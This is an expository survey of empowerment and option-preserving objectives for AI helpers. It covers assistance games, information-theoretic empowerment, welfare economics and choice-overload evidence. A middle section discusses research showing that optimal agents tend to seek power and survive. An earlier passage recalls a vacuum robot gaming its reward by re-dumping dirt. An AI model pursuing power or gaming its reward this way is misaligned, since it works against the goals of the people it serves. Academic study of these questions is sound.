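# Empowerment and the preservation of other agents' options as a proxy for their wellbeing

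## The problem of helping an agent whose goals are unknown

An artificial agent that acts among people changes what they can do, usually without knowing what they want. One line of reinforcement learning research therefore trains the agent to increase, or at least not reduce, a measure of how many different outcomes a person can still bring about, regardless of which outcomes that person wants. The best-known measure is empowerment, roughly the influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Researchers hope that people with more options will usually be better off.

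*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with two small grid worlds. Each contains two agents and an apple that only one of them can eat. The other agent, the helper, is not told about the apple. In the first world, a door blocks the way to the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In the second, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. There the helper can only keep out of the way, because standing at the corridor's entrance would block the path to the apple.

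The *helper* is the agent in training, and the *recipient* is the agent whose options the helper should increase or preserve. Papers also call the recipient the leader, user or human. An *option* is a future state or goal that an agent could still bring about, and the *horizon* is how many steps ahead one counts options.

Coding assistants have the same problem. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who accepts a large block of suggested code and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Even if the code is entirely realistic, it solves a different problem from the one the developer had in mind.

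### Rewards, value and Markov games

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns which actions lead to good results. At each step the world is in some *state*, which might include where everyone stands and whether the door is open. The agent takes an *action* and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. The agent also receives a numerical *reward* at each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

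Later rewards normally count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With γ at 0.99, a goal 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by arriving sooner. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. At 0.99, the interaction would last about 100 steps on average.

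The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. If a recipient is trying to reach a destination, its reward might be 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so the states from which it can arrive soon and reliably have high value. In this framework, value is the closest measure of how well things are going for the recipient, judged by its own goals. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore judge a helper by the reward the recipient receives, even though the helper has no access to that reward during training.

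The setting so far has only one agent. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that other agents can then appear only as fixed parts of the environment, and proposed a wider framework. In a *Markov game*, the agents share one set of states, but each has its own set of actions and its own reward function. All the agents act at every step, and the next state depends on the current state and all their actions together. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. Littman then studied only games between two opponents with exactly opposite interests, including a tiny version of soccer, and noted that such games leave no room for cooperation.

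The same framework describes helping. In the door world, the state includes both agents' positions and the condition of the door. When the helper steps on the switch, it changes the result of the recipient's next step to the right, and so changes the recipient's value without changing the recipient's policy. This description lacks only the helper's reward function. Someone has to supply it, and most of the disagreement in this field is about what it should be.

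In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) add a *bystander* to the Markov game, an agent whom the helper affects but is not meant to serve. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it increasingly hard for the rest of the team to meet. Their helper observes neither the manager's goals nor the team's.

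Experimenters often simplify the problem by keeping the other agents' policies fixed while the helper learns. Franzmeyer and colleagues train the recipient first, freeze its policy, and only then train the helper. The user and bystander in the study by Yang and colleagues also follow fixed policies. This makes it easier to tell what the helper's training did, but it leaves out the way a real person who keeps finding the corridor blocked will start to behave differently.

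### Entropy and mutual information

Several measures of options come from information theory. The *entropy* of an uncertain outcome S measures how spread out its probabilities are, in bits: H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of outcome s. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to set a light switch up or down, and the lamp's state matches the switch's position nine times in ten. The lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.47 bits remain once the switch's position is known, so the mutual information is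 0.53 bits.

Franzmeyer and colleagues build their measure on the entropy of the recipient's future states, while *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the mutual information between the recipient's actions and those states. Entropy can be high even when mutual information is zero. For example, a lamp that flickers on and off at random, whatever the switch does, has 1 bit of entropy but no mutual information with the switch.

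### Telling the helper what the recipient wants

With *direct reward specification*, the designer trains the helper on the recipient's own reward or on a reward the designer has written. This is easy in the apple worlds, where the designer can reward the helper whenever the recipient gets the apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such a helper for comparison, and the recipient always succeeded. There is little reason to use another method when the reward is available and correct.

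A reward written by a designer may fail to capture what the designer wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever. Wording the reward more carefully may not be enough. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) doubt that a consistent scalar reward for human preferences exists, and point out that people may not know their own goals or may change them.

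Knowing an agent's goal also doesn't determine how to help. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. If the robot is rewarded only for the person's arrival, both options earn the same reward unless one is faster.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

*Goal inference* means estimating what the recipient wants by observing its behaviour, then helping it get that. The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that the observed behaviour maximises. The standard version assumes that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the method needs a further rule to choose among them.

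Inverse reinforcement learning is also circular here, which Franzmeyer and colleagues give as a reason for leaving it out of their comparisons. Inferring the goal from expert demonstrations requires a recipient that can demonstrate reaching it, but a recipient behind a closed door cannot show how it gets to the apple. The recipient's best behavior depends on the helper's policy, which is still unknown.

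Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as a Markov game, now known as the *assistance game*, between a human and a robot who share one reward function. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. At the start, θ and the first state are drawn at random from a distribution known to both players, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the shared reward. Because the robot receives the human's actual reward, it gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching θ to the robot.

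An example in the paper shows why teaching differs from acting well. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A human with θ = 0.51 slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that reads this as ordinary expert behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5. If every value was equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human instead made one of each, giving up 0.02, a robot that understood the signal would make 50 of each, worth 50.

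The signal works only because both sides know what a human with a stronger preference would have done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot still does not have to remember the full history, because some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

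Goal inference therefore has to start with a set of candidate goals, their probabilities, and a model of how the recipient would behave given each goal. The set must include the true goal. A figure in the paper by Du and colleagues shows a robot that controls four doors and watches a person heading for door C. The robot infers that the person wants door B and opens it, so the person is stuck. This can happen because the person behaves less rationally than the model expects, or because the set of candidate goals is wrong.

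Long lists of candidate goals no longer look like the decisive obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) approximately solved an assistance game in a world based on the video game Minecraft. The helper assists with building a house whose plan it cannot see. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 candidates. Working with a simulated human on houses that were new to it, the helper cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158 and did about 27% of the construction itself. Both requirements remain, however. The candidate goals came from a dataset of real Minecraft houses, and no such dataset exists for many kinds of assistance. The model of the human also took considerable work.

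A helper can also learn from the results of its actions. In the repeated game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the helper sees the human's action and, after each round, the reward, but never the preference behind the action. It cannot work out what a different response would have earned, because that depends on the hidden preference. The helper can also ask the human. In an assistance game it has a reason to do so, but Ellis and colleagues note that clarifying questions interrupt people and can make the help feel like a burden.

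### Measuring options instead

The remaining approach is to reward the helper for what the recipient can bring about, regardless of what the recipient wants. In the door world, the helper would stand on the switch because the recipient can reach more places with the door open, and the helper's reward would not depend on the apple.

Measuring options requires knowledge of how the world works instead of knowledge of what the recipient wants. In the four-door figure, a robot that measures options opens doors B and C. It doesn't open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. The robot doesn't need to know where the person is going, but it does need to know the person's size and the layout of the building, because counting open doors would give the wrong answer.

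Some methods require the helper to know much more than others. Franzmeyer and colleagues designed theirs to work from observed changes of state alone. Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which to try out the recipient's possible actions. Myers and colleagues assume little more than that the recipient has identifiable actions. The method in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is more demanding. It gives the helper a model of how the world changes and a model of how people would behave under each of many possible goals. The second model resembles the one in an assistance game, but the helper never forms a belief about which goal a person actually has. Heitzig and Potham think such beliefs are a poor foundation, since human goals change and behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

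Ellis and colleagues instead classify the approach as a special case of the assistance game in which a measure of options replaces the unknown reward. The label matters little, but this description makes the risk clear. The helper maximises the measure, which benefits the recipient only to the extent that it correlates with what the recipient cares about.

### The four-room example

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. A recipient stands in a hall with four buttons, one for each of four rooms. It presses one button, which takes it to a room. The helper can open or shut the rooms' doors but does not know which room the recipient would like to be in. In cases A, B and C, the recipient presses each button equally often.

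- Case A: all four doors are open, and each button leads to its own room.
- Case B: the helper has shut the doors of rooms 3 and 4. Button 3 now leads to room 1 and button 4 to room 2, while buttons 1 and 2 work as before.
- Case C: the doors are open but the buttons are broken. Any press leads to one of the four rooms at random, each with the same probability.
- Case D: the doors are open and the buttons work as in case A, but the recipient always presses button 1.

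Direct reward specification would require knowing which room the recipient wants. Goal inference would require observing some button presses, and case D shows how these could mislead. The recipient may press button 1 because it likes room 1, out of habit, or because it never noticed the other buttons, and the presses look the same whatever the reason. A helper that measures options can ignore the recipient's motive, but case D also raises the question of whether a room that the recipient could enter but never does should count as an option.

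## Why more options might mean greater wellbeing, and when they do not

Whether options can stand in for wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is. On one account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On another, how well a life goes depends on how it feels to the person living it. A third account, from the economist Amartya Sen, defines wellbeing by what a person is able to do and be, including things they never choose to do.

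These accounts differ on case D, in which all four rooms are open and the recipient always presses button 1. Suppose it does so because it likes room 1, and the helper then shuts the other three doors. The recipient still gets what it wants, and if it never finds out, it feels no different, but on Sen's account it has lost some wellbeing. Options are part of wellbeing on Sen's account. On the other two they are only a means to it, so someone has to show that having more options leads to greater wellbeing.

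Most experiments, like those of Franzmeyer and colleagues, judge wellbeing by the recipient's reward, and Myers and colleagues also relate their measure to reward. This simplifies the first account, since a simulated recipient has one fixed goal that the experimenter knows. Reward can't measure regret, boredom or the satisfaction of having made up one's own mind.

### Freedom of choice in welfare economics

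Sen set out the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, and developed it over the following decades. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A *capability* is the set of functionings the person could achieve. In Sen's best-known example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could eat. Sen thought any account of their wellbeing should reflect that difference. He also distrusted satisfaction as a measure, because people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can get. Case D could be an example, if the recipient presses button 1 only because the other doors used to be locked.

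Heitzig and Potham say the capability approach inspired their measure, but they leave out an important part of it, Sen's focus on the things people have reason to value. That focus requires a judgement about which things those are. Heitzig and Potham let a goal be any set of states a human might want, partly because they think a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Their helper therefore needs no theory of the good life, but it has no grounds for treating the ability to eat as more important than the ability to stand in a particular corner.

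Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed where a ranking without such judgements leads. They compared menus of options purely by the freedom of choice each menu offers, and proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
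- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. In the four-room example, room 1 alone offers the same freedom as room 3 alone. By the third axiom, adding room 2 to each keeps them equal, so rooms 1 and 2 offer as much freedom as rooms 2 and 3. Room 2 alone also offers the same freedom as room 4 alone, so by the same step, adding room 3 to each, rooms 2 and 3 offer as much freedom as rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 1 and 2 therefore offer exactly as much freedom as rooms 3 and 4, even if the first pair is comfortable and the second pair is flooded.

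Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this ranking, and pointed out that it ignores how different the options are. Someone who can travel by train or by blue car seems to gain little from a red car, yet under the third axiom a choice between the two cars ranks equally with a choice between a train and a car. Sen objected that the ranking also ignores quality, since a choice among three dreadful things counts for as much as a choice among three excellent ones. The same objections apply to any helper that only counts what the recipient can reach. For example, when a person can attain every goal with certainty, Heitzig and Potham's measure depends only on the number of goals.

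David Kreps (1979) had already found a way to bring quality in. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* considers a person who picks a menu today and an item from it later. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. He proved that a person who ranks menus in this way acts as if the value of a menu A were

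V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ u(x, s),

where x ranges over the items on the menu, s ranges over tastes the person might turn out to have, and u(x, s) is how good item x would be given taste s. In other words, one takes the best available item for each possible taste and adds up the results. Suppose the recipient may later want to rest or to work, and the rooms suit these wishes as follows.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
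|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to rest | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants to work | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With all four rooms open, the menu is worth 3 + 4 = 7. With only rooms 1 and 2 open, as in case B, it is worth 3 + 1 = 4. But rooms 1 and 3 alone are also worth 7, so the helper could shut the other two doors without any loss. Flexibility has value here because the person's future tastes are uncertain, and the number of options no longer matters in itself.

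This is probably the best economic argument for preserving options, but it uses information that the helper does not have. Kreps derived the tastes from the person's own ranking of menus. A helper that knows nothing about the recipient has to make up a set of possible tastes, and if it treats all rooms alike, it is only counting rooms.

### Options that are useful for most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked out what follows from treating all states alike. Their subject was the behaviour of AI agents themselves. Several researchers had argued for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Turner and colleagues defined an agent's POWER as its average ability to achieve goals:

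POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over a distribution of reward functions R, and V\* is the value of state s to an agent that follows the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step. The formula has the same form as Kreps's sum, with reward functions in place of tastes.

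To calculate POWER for the four rooms, assume that the reward in each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the recipient stays in whichever room it enters. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. POWER is therefore 0.80 in case A, with four rooms, and 0.67 in case B, with two. It is 0.50 in case C, where the recipient cannot choose a room because the buttons are broken. Adding a fifth room to case A would raise POWER by only 0.03.

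Case D also scores 0.80, provided the recipient would press a different button if it wanted a different room. Turner and colleagues noticed that this condition can fail. Some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore defined a second version of POWER, which uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each reward function instead of the best one. Under this version, case D falls to 0.50 if the recipient would press button 1 whichever room it wanted, the same score as with broken buttons.

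Their theorem is about which actions are optimal. Suppose an agent is at a fork with one room to the left and three to the right. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to the rooms, the highest reward is on the right three quarters of the time, and in those cases a patient agent should go right. In the general proof, the possibilities on the right include a copy of those on the left. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states produces another that makes right the better choice. Left therefore can't be optimal for more of the rearrangements than right is.

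The paper finds that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, meaning that at least half of the rearrangements of any given reward function do. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share from a half to three quarters for avoiding the dead end in one of the original examples. The requirements on the environment are easier to meet when agents care only about their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single final screen and survival leads to thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

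Researchers usually cite instrumental convergence as a reason to worry about AI. Franzmeyer and colleagues used it to argue that if open options are useful to agents with almost any goal, a helper that opens options for another agent will probably be useful even without knowing that agent's goal. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any one agent.

That is a large concession, because a recipient has one set of goals at a time. If it wants the room on the left of the fork, it gains nothing when most rearrangements favour the right. The share of three quarters is a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others. Human goals are not spread evenly over the states of the world, since far more people want to get into the kitchen than into the broom cupboard.

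The action that leads to more POWER can also be the wrong choice for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state that can reach three final states and has a POWER of 0.75. Going north-east leads to a state that can reach only two of the three and has a POWER of 0.67. But north-east is the quicker way to those two, so it is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions, those for which the agent doesn't want the third final state.

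The theorem is also limited to POWER and does not cover the information-based measures that most helpers maximise. Turner and colleagues compare two starting points that have the same empowerment at every horizon. POWER is higher at the starting point where the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently than at the one where the first choice fixes the second.

A better measure of options could repair this only in part. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility. For that decision-maker, a situation that offers every prospect another offers, and some more besides, is never worse, and for some goals it is better. This is the most secure part of the case for options. Tarsney adds that most real actions open some possibilities and close others, and proves that no complete ranking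 of situations can then be right for every kind of unknown goal.

His counterexample can be stated with four rooms. One set of controls lets the recipient rule out one room, after which it ends up in one of the other three at random. Another set lets it pick a room that it will reach half the time, with a one-in-six chance of ending up in each of the others. A recipient that is happy anywhere except in one room should prefer the first set, which always satisfies it, to the second, which does so five times in six. A recipient that likes only one room should prefer the second set, which gets it there half the time, compared with a third of the time for the first. Any measure that gives each situation a single number will therefore rank the two sets wrongly for at least one of these recipients.

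A helper needs only the claim that power would help agents to achieve many goals. Sceptics of instrumental convergence have mostly attacked the further claim that agents will therefore pursue power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims and argues that leading defences fail to establish a strong enough version of the second. He also gives an example that matters for helpers. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A recipient may feel the same about options that come at someone else's expense, and a measure of its options alone does not account for that.

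### A bound on the recipient's reward

Myers and colleagues approached the problem from the other end and tried to prove that high empowerment implies high reward. Their quantity is *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the human's current action and a later state, given how the human actually behaves, added up over time with discounting. In the latest version of their paper, from January 2025, Myers and colleagues state the result as

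√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the human's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. They describe it as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

The result assumes that the human is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. The number β sets how strongly value affects the choice. When β is zero, the human acts at random, and when it is high, the human nearly always picks the best action. The result also assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is favoured in advance. J is an average over all these functions. The human must be able to reach every state given enough time, and the horizon must be long enough, with γ close to 1.

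The proof goes roughly as follows. Over a very long horizon, the effects of any single action fade. An early action then gives information about the distant future only by indicating the human's goal, which also shapes everything the human does later. The action therefore can't give more information about the future than it gives about the goal. That information is limited because a Boltzmann-rational human always acts somewhat randomly, and more so when β is low.

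Rearranging the inequality shows that J is at least (e/β)√E. Raising E therefore raises the lower bound on J, but does not necessarily raise J itself. For example, if β equals e, J is at least √E, so a helper who raises E from 0.04 to 0.25 raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.5. If the human's average reward meanwhile falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the helper has done harm even though the bound held throughout. For a given E, the bound is also lower the more rational the human is. And because J is an average over all possible reward functions, even a high bound would not show how well the actual human is doing.

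The proof also needs a stronger assumption than that every state can be reached. The recipient in case A can reach every room from the hall, but it stays in the room it enters, so the effect of its first action never fades. Its effective empowerment is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, the unit the formula uses. With β at 1, the bound would make its average reward at least 3.2, although the maximum possible is 1. The result therefore can't apply to environments where early choices are permanent, which are where people most want to keep their options open.

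The proof also seems to have a gap. One lemma limits the relevant information to (β/e)², but the next step multiplies that limit by the square of an expected value that is at most 1. The lemma does not justify this stricter limit. The bound is better read as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee that it is safe.

### Agency and the evidence on choice

A more direct argument is that wellbeing requires agency, so a person who loses control over their future is worse off whatever else they receive. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make this claim in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* and link it to Sen's capability approach. They worry about AI systems that do what people intend but gradually change those intentions. Drawing on psychology and neuroscience, they point out that feeling in control is an unreliable sign of being in control, so people may not notice when they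 lose it.

One definition of agency is the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to wellbeing. In the formal version, a function scores each of a person's goals by how useful it is in the long run and how able the person is to achieve it, and agency is the sum of these scores. Because the definition counts only goals that promote wellbeing, it follows almost automatically that losing agency is bad for wellbeing. A helper that measures options without knowing which ones are good for the recipient is not measuring agency in this sense.

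Mitelut and colleagues also saw that a plain sum would let a large gain in one goal outweigh the complete loss of others. They therefore multiply the new score of any goal that has become worse by a penalty factor. But a goal that disappears has a new score of zero, and multiplying zero by the penalty changes nothing. Suppose four goals each score 1, and an action raises the first to 5 and wipes out the other three. The total rises from 4 to 5 with or without the penalty, so the action still counts as an improvement, which is the result the penalty was meant to prevent. A penalty on the size of the loss would avoid this.

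The argument is conceptual, and it leaves open whether people do better with more options. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), which describes an experiment with a grocery store tasting booth that displayed either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller display. Researchers call this effect *choice overload*.

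Later work found that the effect is far from general. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, 2010) combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis* (Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman, 2015) looked for the source of those differences and found that larger assortments did more harm when the options were hard to compare, when the decision was difficult, when people were unsure what they liked, and when they were trying to choose rather than just browse.

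So more choice is not generally bad for people, but the exceptions matter for a helper. People who are unsure what they want are also those whose goals are hardest for a helper to infer, and that difficulty is the main reason for measuring options instead. The harm comes from having to compare the options. Unlocking a door does the recipient no harm if it can ignore the door, but making it read through a list of forty doors does. None of the measures so far includes the effort of choosing.

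Evidence also suggests that people seek out options without being told to. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, analysed data from almost 30,000 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones, which they can then combine further. In the model that best explained their choices, players favoured elements likely to open up many further combinations, and not merely ones they had tried less often. This supports the idea that people value being able to do more. But making more things is the aim of the game, and the study did not measure whether players' choices made them better off.

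### When losing an option helps

Tarsney's result that extra options never hurt applies to someone who acts alone, but it can fail when other people respond to the options a person has. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each decides whether to swerve. The table lists the player's payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
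|---|---|---|
| Player swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which both swerve half the time. The player then averages 2 whether it swerves (half of 3 plus half of 1) or goes straight (half of 4 plus half of 0). Now suppose the player's steering wheel comes off and the other driver sees it. The other driver gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and the player gets 4. Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

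A helper that reattached the wheel would double the player's options but halve the player's payoff if the drivers went back to the mixed equilibrium. The helper would also have trouble learning this from a simulation that holds the other driver's policy fixed. If the other driver swerves half the time no matter what, the player gets 2 with or without the wheel, because the benefit of removing it comes entirely from the other driver's reaction. Removing the wheel is also risky, since both drivers get 0 if both wheels come off.

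People also limit their own options when there is no opponent. Someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert, which contradicts Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a theory of choice for such cases, in which an option can do harm because resisting it takes effort. A helper that added dessert to the menu would undo the person's deliberate choice to avoid it.

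Many of the things people want most are commitments, which reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer places to go on vacation after deciding to have a child. They do not want an assistant to prevent families from having children, and they list this conflict between what people want and how many options they have as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

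## Measuring what another agent can influence and reach

A helper that trains on the recipient's options needs a number for every situation the two might be in. The most widely used measure comes from research unrelated to helping. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity that any organism could use to judge which situations to prefer. They started from narrower examples, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium or the money in a person's bank account, and argued that each is worth having because it brings more potential for control.

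### Empowerment as a channel capacity

In information theory, a sender puts a signal into a *channel* and a receiver gets a signal out, which noise may have altered. The *capacity* of the channel is the largest mutual information there could be between the two signals, over all the ways the sender might choose what to send. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent's actions at one end of the channel and what the agent later senses at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

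Empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s).

Here s is the current state, A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Sₙ is the state it senses afterwards. The maximum ranges over all probability distributions over action sequences. When a helper measures a recipient's empowerment, the actions are the recipient's, and the helper's own behaviour is part of the channel. The helper can therefore raise the recipient's empowerment by opening a door, before the recipient has done anything.

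The horizon is the number of steps, n. A recipient with five possible actions at each step has 5ⁿ possible action sequences, and the definition treats each sequence as one input.

The distribution of sequences, which Du and colleagues call the *probing distribution*, is used only to measure empowerment and does not describe how the agent behaves or should behave. A person who sits still all day therefore has as much empowerment as a restless person in the same chair. Klyubin and colleagues asked readers to imagine an agent with "free will" that could carry out any sequence.

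The sequences are also *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses all n actions in advance and can't adjust them to what it observes along the way. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at random before the recipient presses a button. After green, the left button leads to room 1 and the right button to room 2, and after red the rooms are swapped. A recipient that has to choose its button in advance cannot influence which room it ends up in, so its empowerment over these two steps is zero. If it can see the lamp before choosing, it can pick its room and has 1 bit of empowerment.

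Salge, Glackin and Polani expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require a great deal of computation (*Empowerment – An Introduction*, 2013). Some later definitions allow for it anyway. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed action sequences with policies that react to events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses *directed information*, which adds up how much the actions so far reveal about each new state beyond what the earlier states revealed.

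In a deterministic environment, measuring an agent's empowerment only requires counting the distinct states it can reach. If there are N, its empowerment is log₂ N. The action sequence determines the final state, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). That entropy is highest, at log₂ N, when all N states are equally likely, and some distribution over action sequences makes them so.

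Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a 10-by-10 maze, in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The agent has 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined positions, where it can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it can reach 46. Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so doubling that number adds 1 bit. By the same measure, giving a recipient access to a second room adds 1 bit to their empowerment, while adding a fifth room adds only 0.32.

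Noise lowers empowerment even if every state remains reachable. Suppose two buttons lead to two rooms, but each button sends the recipient to the wrong room 10% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the unreliable light switch. The recipient does best by pressing both buttons equally often, which gives it an empowerment of 0.53 bits instead of 1. Pressing button 1 nine times in ten would give only 0.21 bits.

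When some actions are noisier than others, one has to search for the best probing distribution, usually with the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*. It starts with equal probabilities, measures how much each action's results differ from the average, shifts probability towards the actions that differ most, and repeats. Suppose two buttons each lead reliably to a different room, and a third leads to either room at random. The first round raises the reliable buttons from 0.33 to 0.4 each and lowers the random one to 0.2. The random button's probability eventually shrinks towards zero, and empowerment is 1 bit, the same as without that button. More generally, an extra action can never lower an agent's empowerment.

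### Effective empowerment

Because empowerment takes a maximum, it has the same problem as the version of POWER that gave people credit for picking the winning lottery ticket. If a door is locked with a four-digit keypad code, empowerment over a long enough horizon counts the room behind it whether or not the recipient knows the code. Heitzig and Potham criticise channel capacity for leaving out bounded rationality, people's limited ability to find the actions that would serve them.

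*Effective empowerment*, the quantity in the bound on the recipient's reward, is calculated from the recipient's actual behaviour rather than by taking a maximum. Ji and colleagues trace the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy, who called this quantity "actualized" empowerment. They call the original version "potential" empowerment and illustrate the difference with a hiker at the top of a mountain. The hiker's potential empowerment is high because many different trails lead down, but effective empowerment is high only if the hiker takes different trails on different occasions.

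The main reason to prefer effective empowerment is practical. Myers and colleagues note that a helper can collect samples only of how the recipient behaves now, not of how a more capable recipient would behave. Ellis and colleagues also adopt effective empowerment as the computationally tractable alternative. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous environments with many dimensions, whereas several methods do so for effective empowerment or something close to it. Myers and colleagues also prefer effective empowerment in principle, because they want to help people reach the states those people seem to want, not all states.

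Definitions of effective empowerment differ in how many actions they include. Myers and colleagues use the recipient's current action and the state a random number of steps later. Yang and colleagues use a sequence of actions and the state at the end of it.

The longer version needs care because mutual information has no direction. If a recipient notices that it has started to rain and puts up an umbrella, its actions give information about the later weather but have no effect on it. Salge and colleagues avoid this problem in the original measure by asking what would happen if one imposed each action from outside. Directed information also avoids the problem because it does not count rain that started before the umbrella went up as an effect of the umbrella.

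Empowerment is a maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the recipient's actual behaviour. Effective empowerment therefore cannot exceed empowerment, as long as both use directed information and allow the same feedback.

### Discrete, entropic and immediate choice

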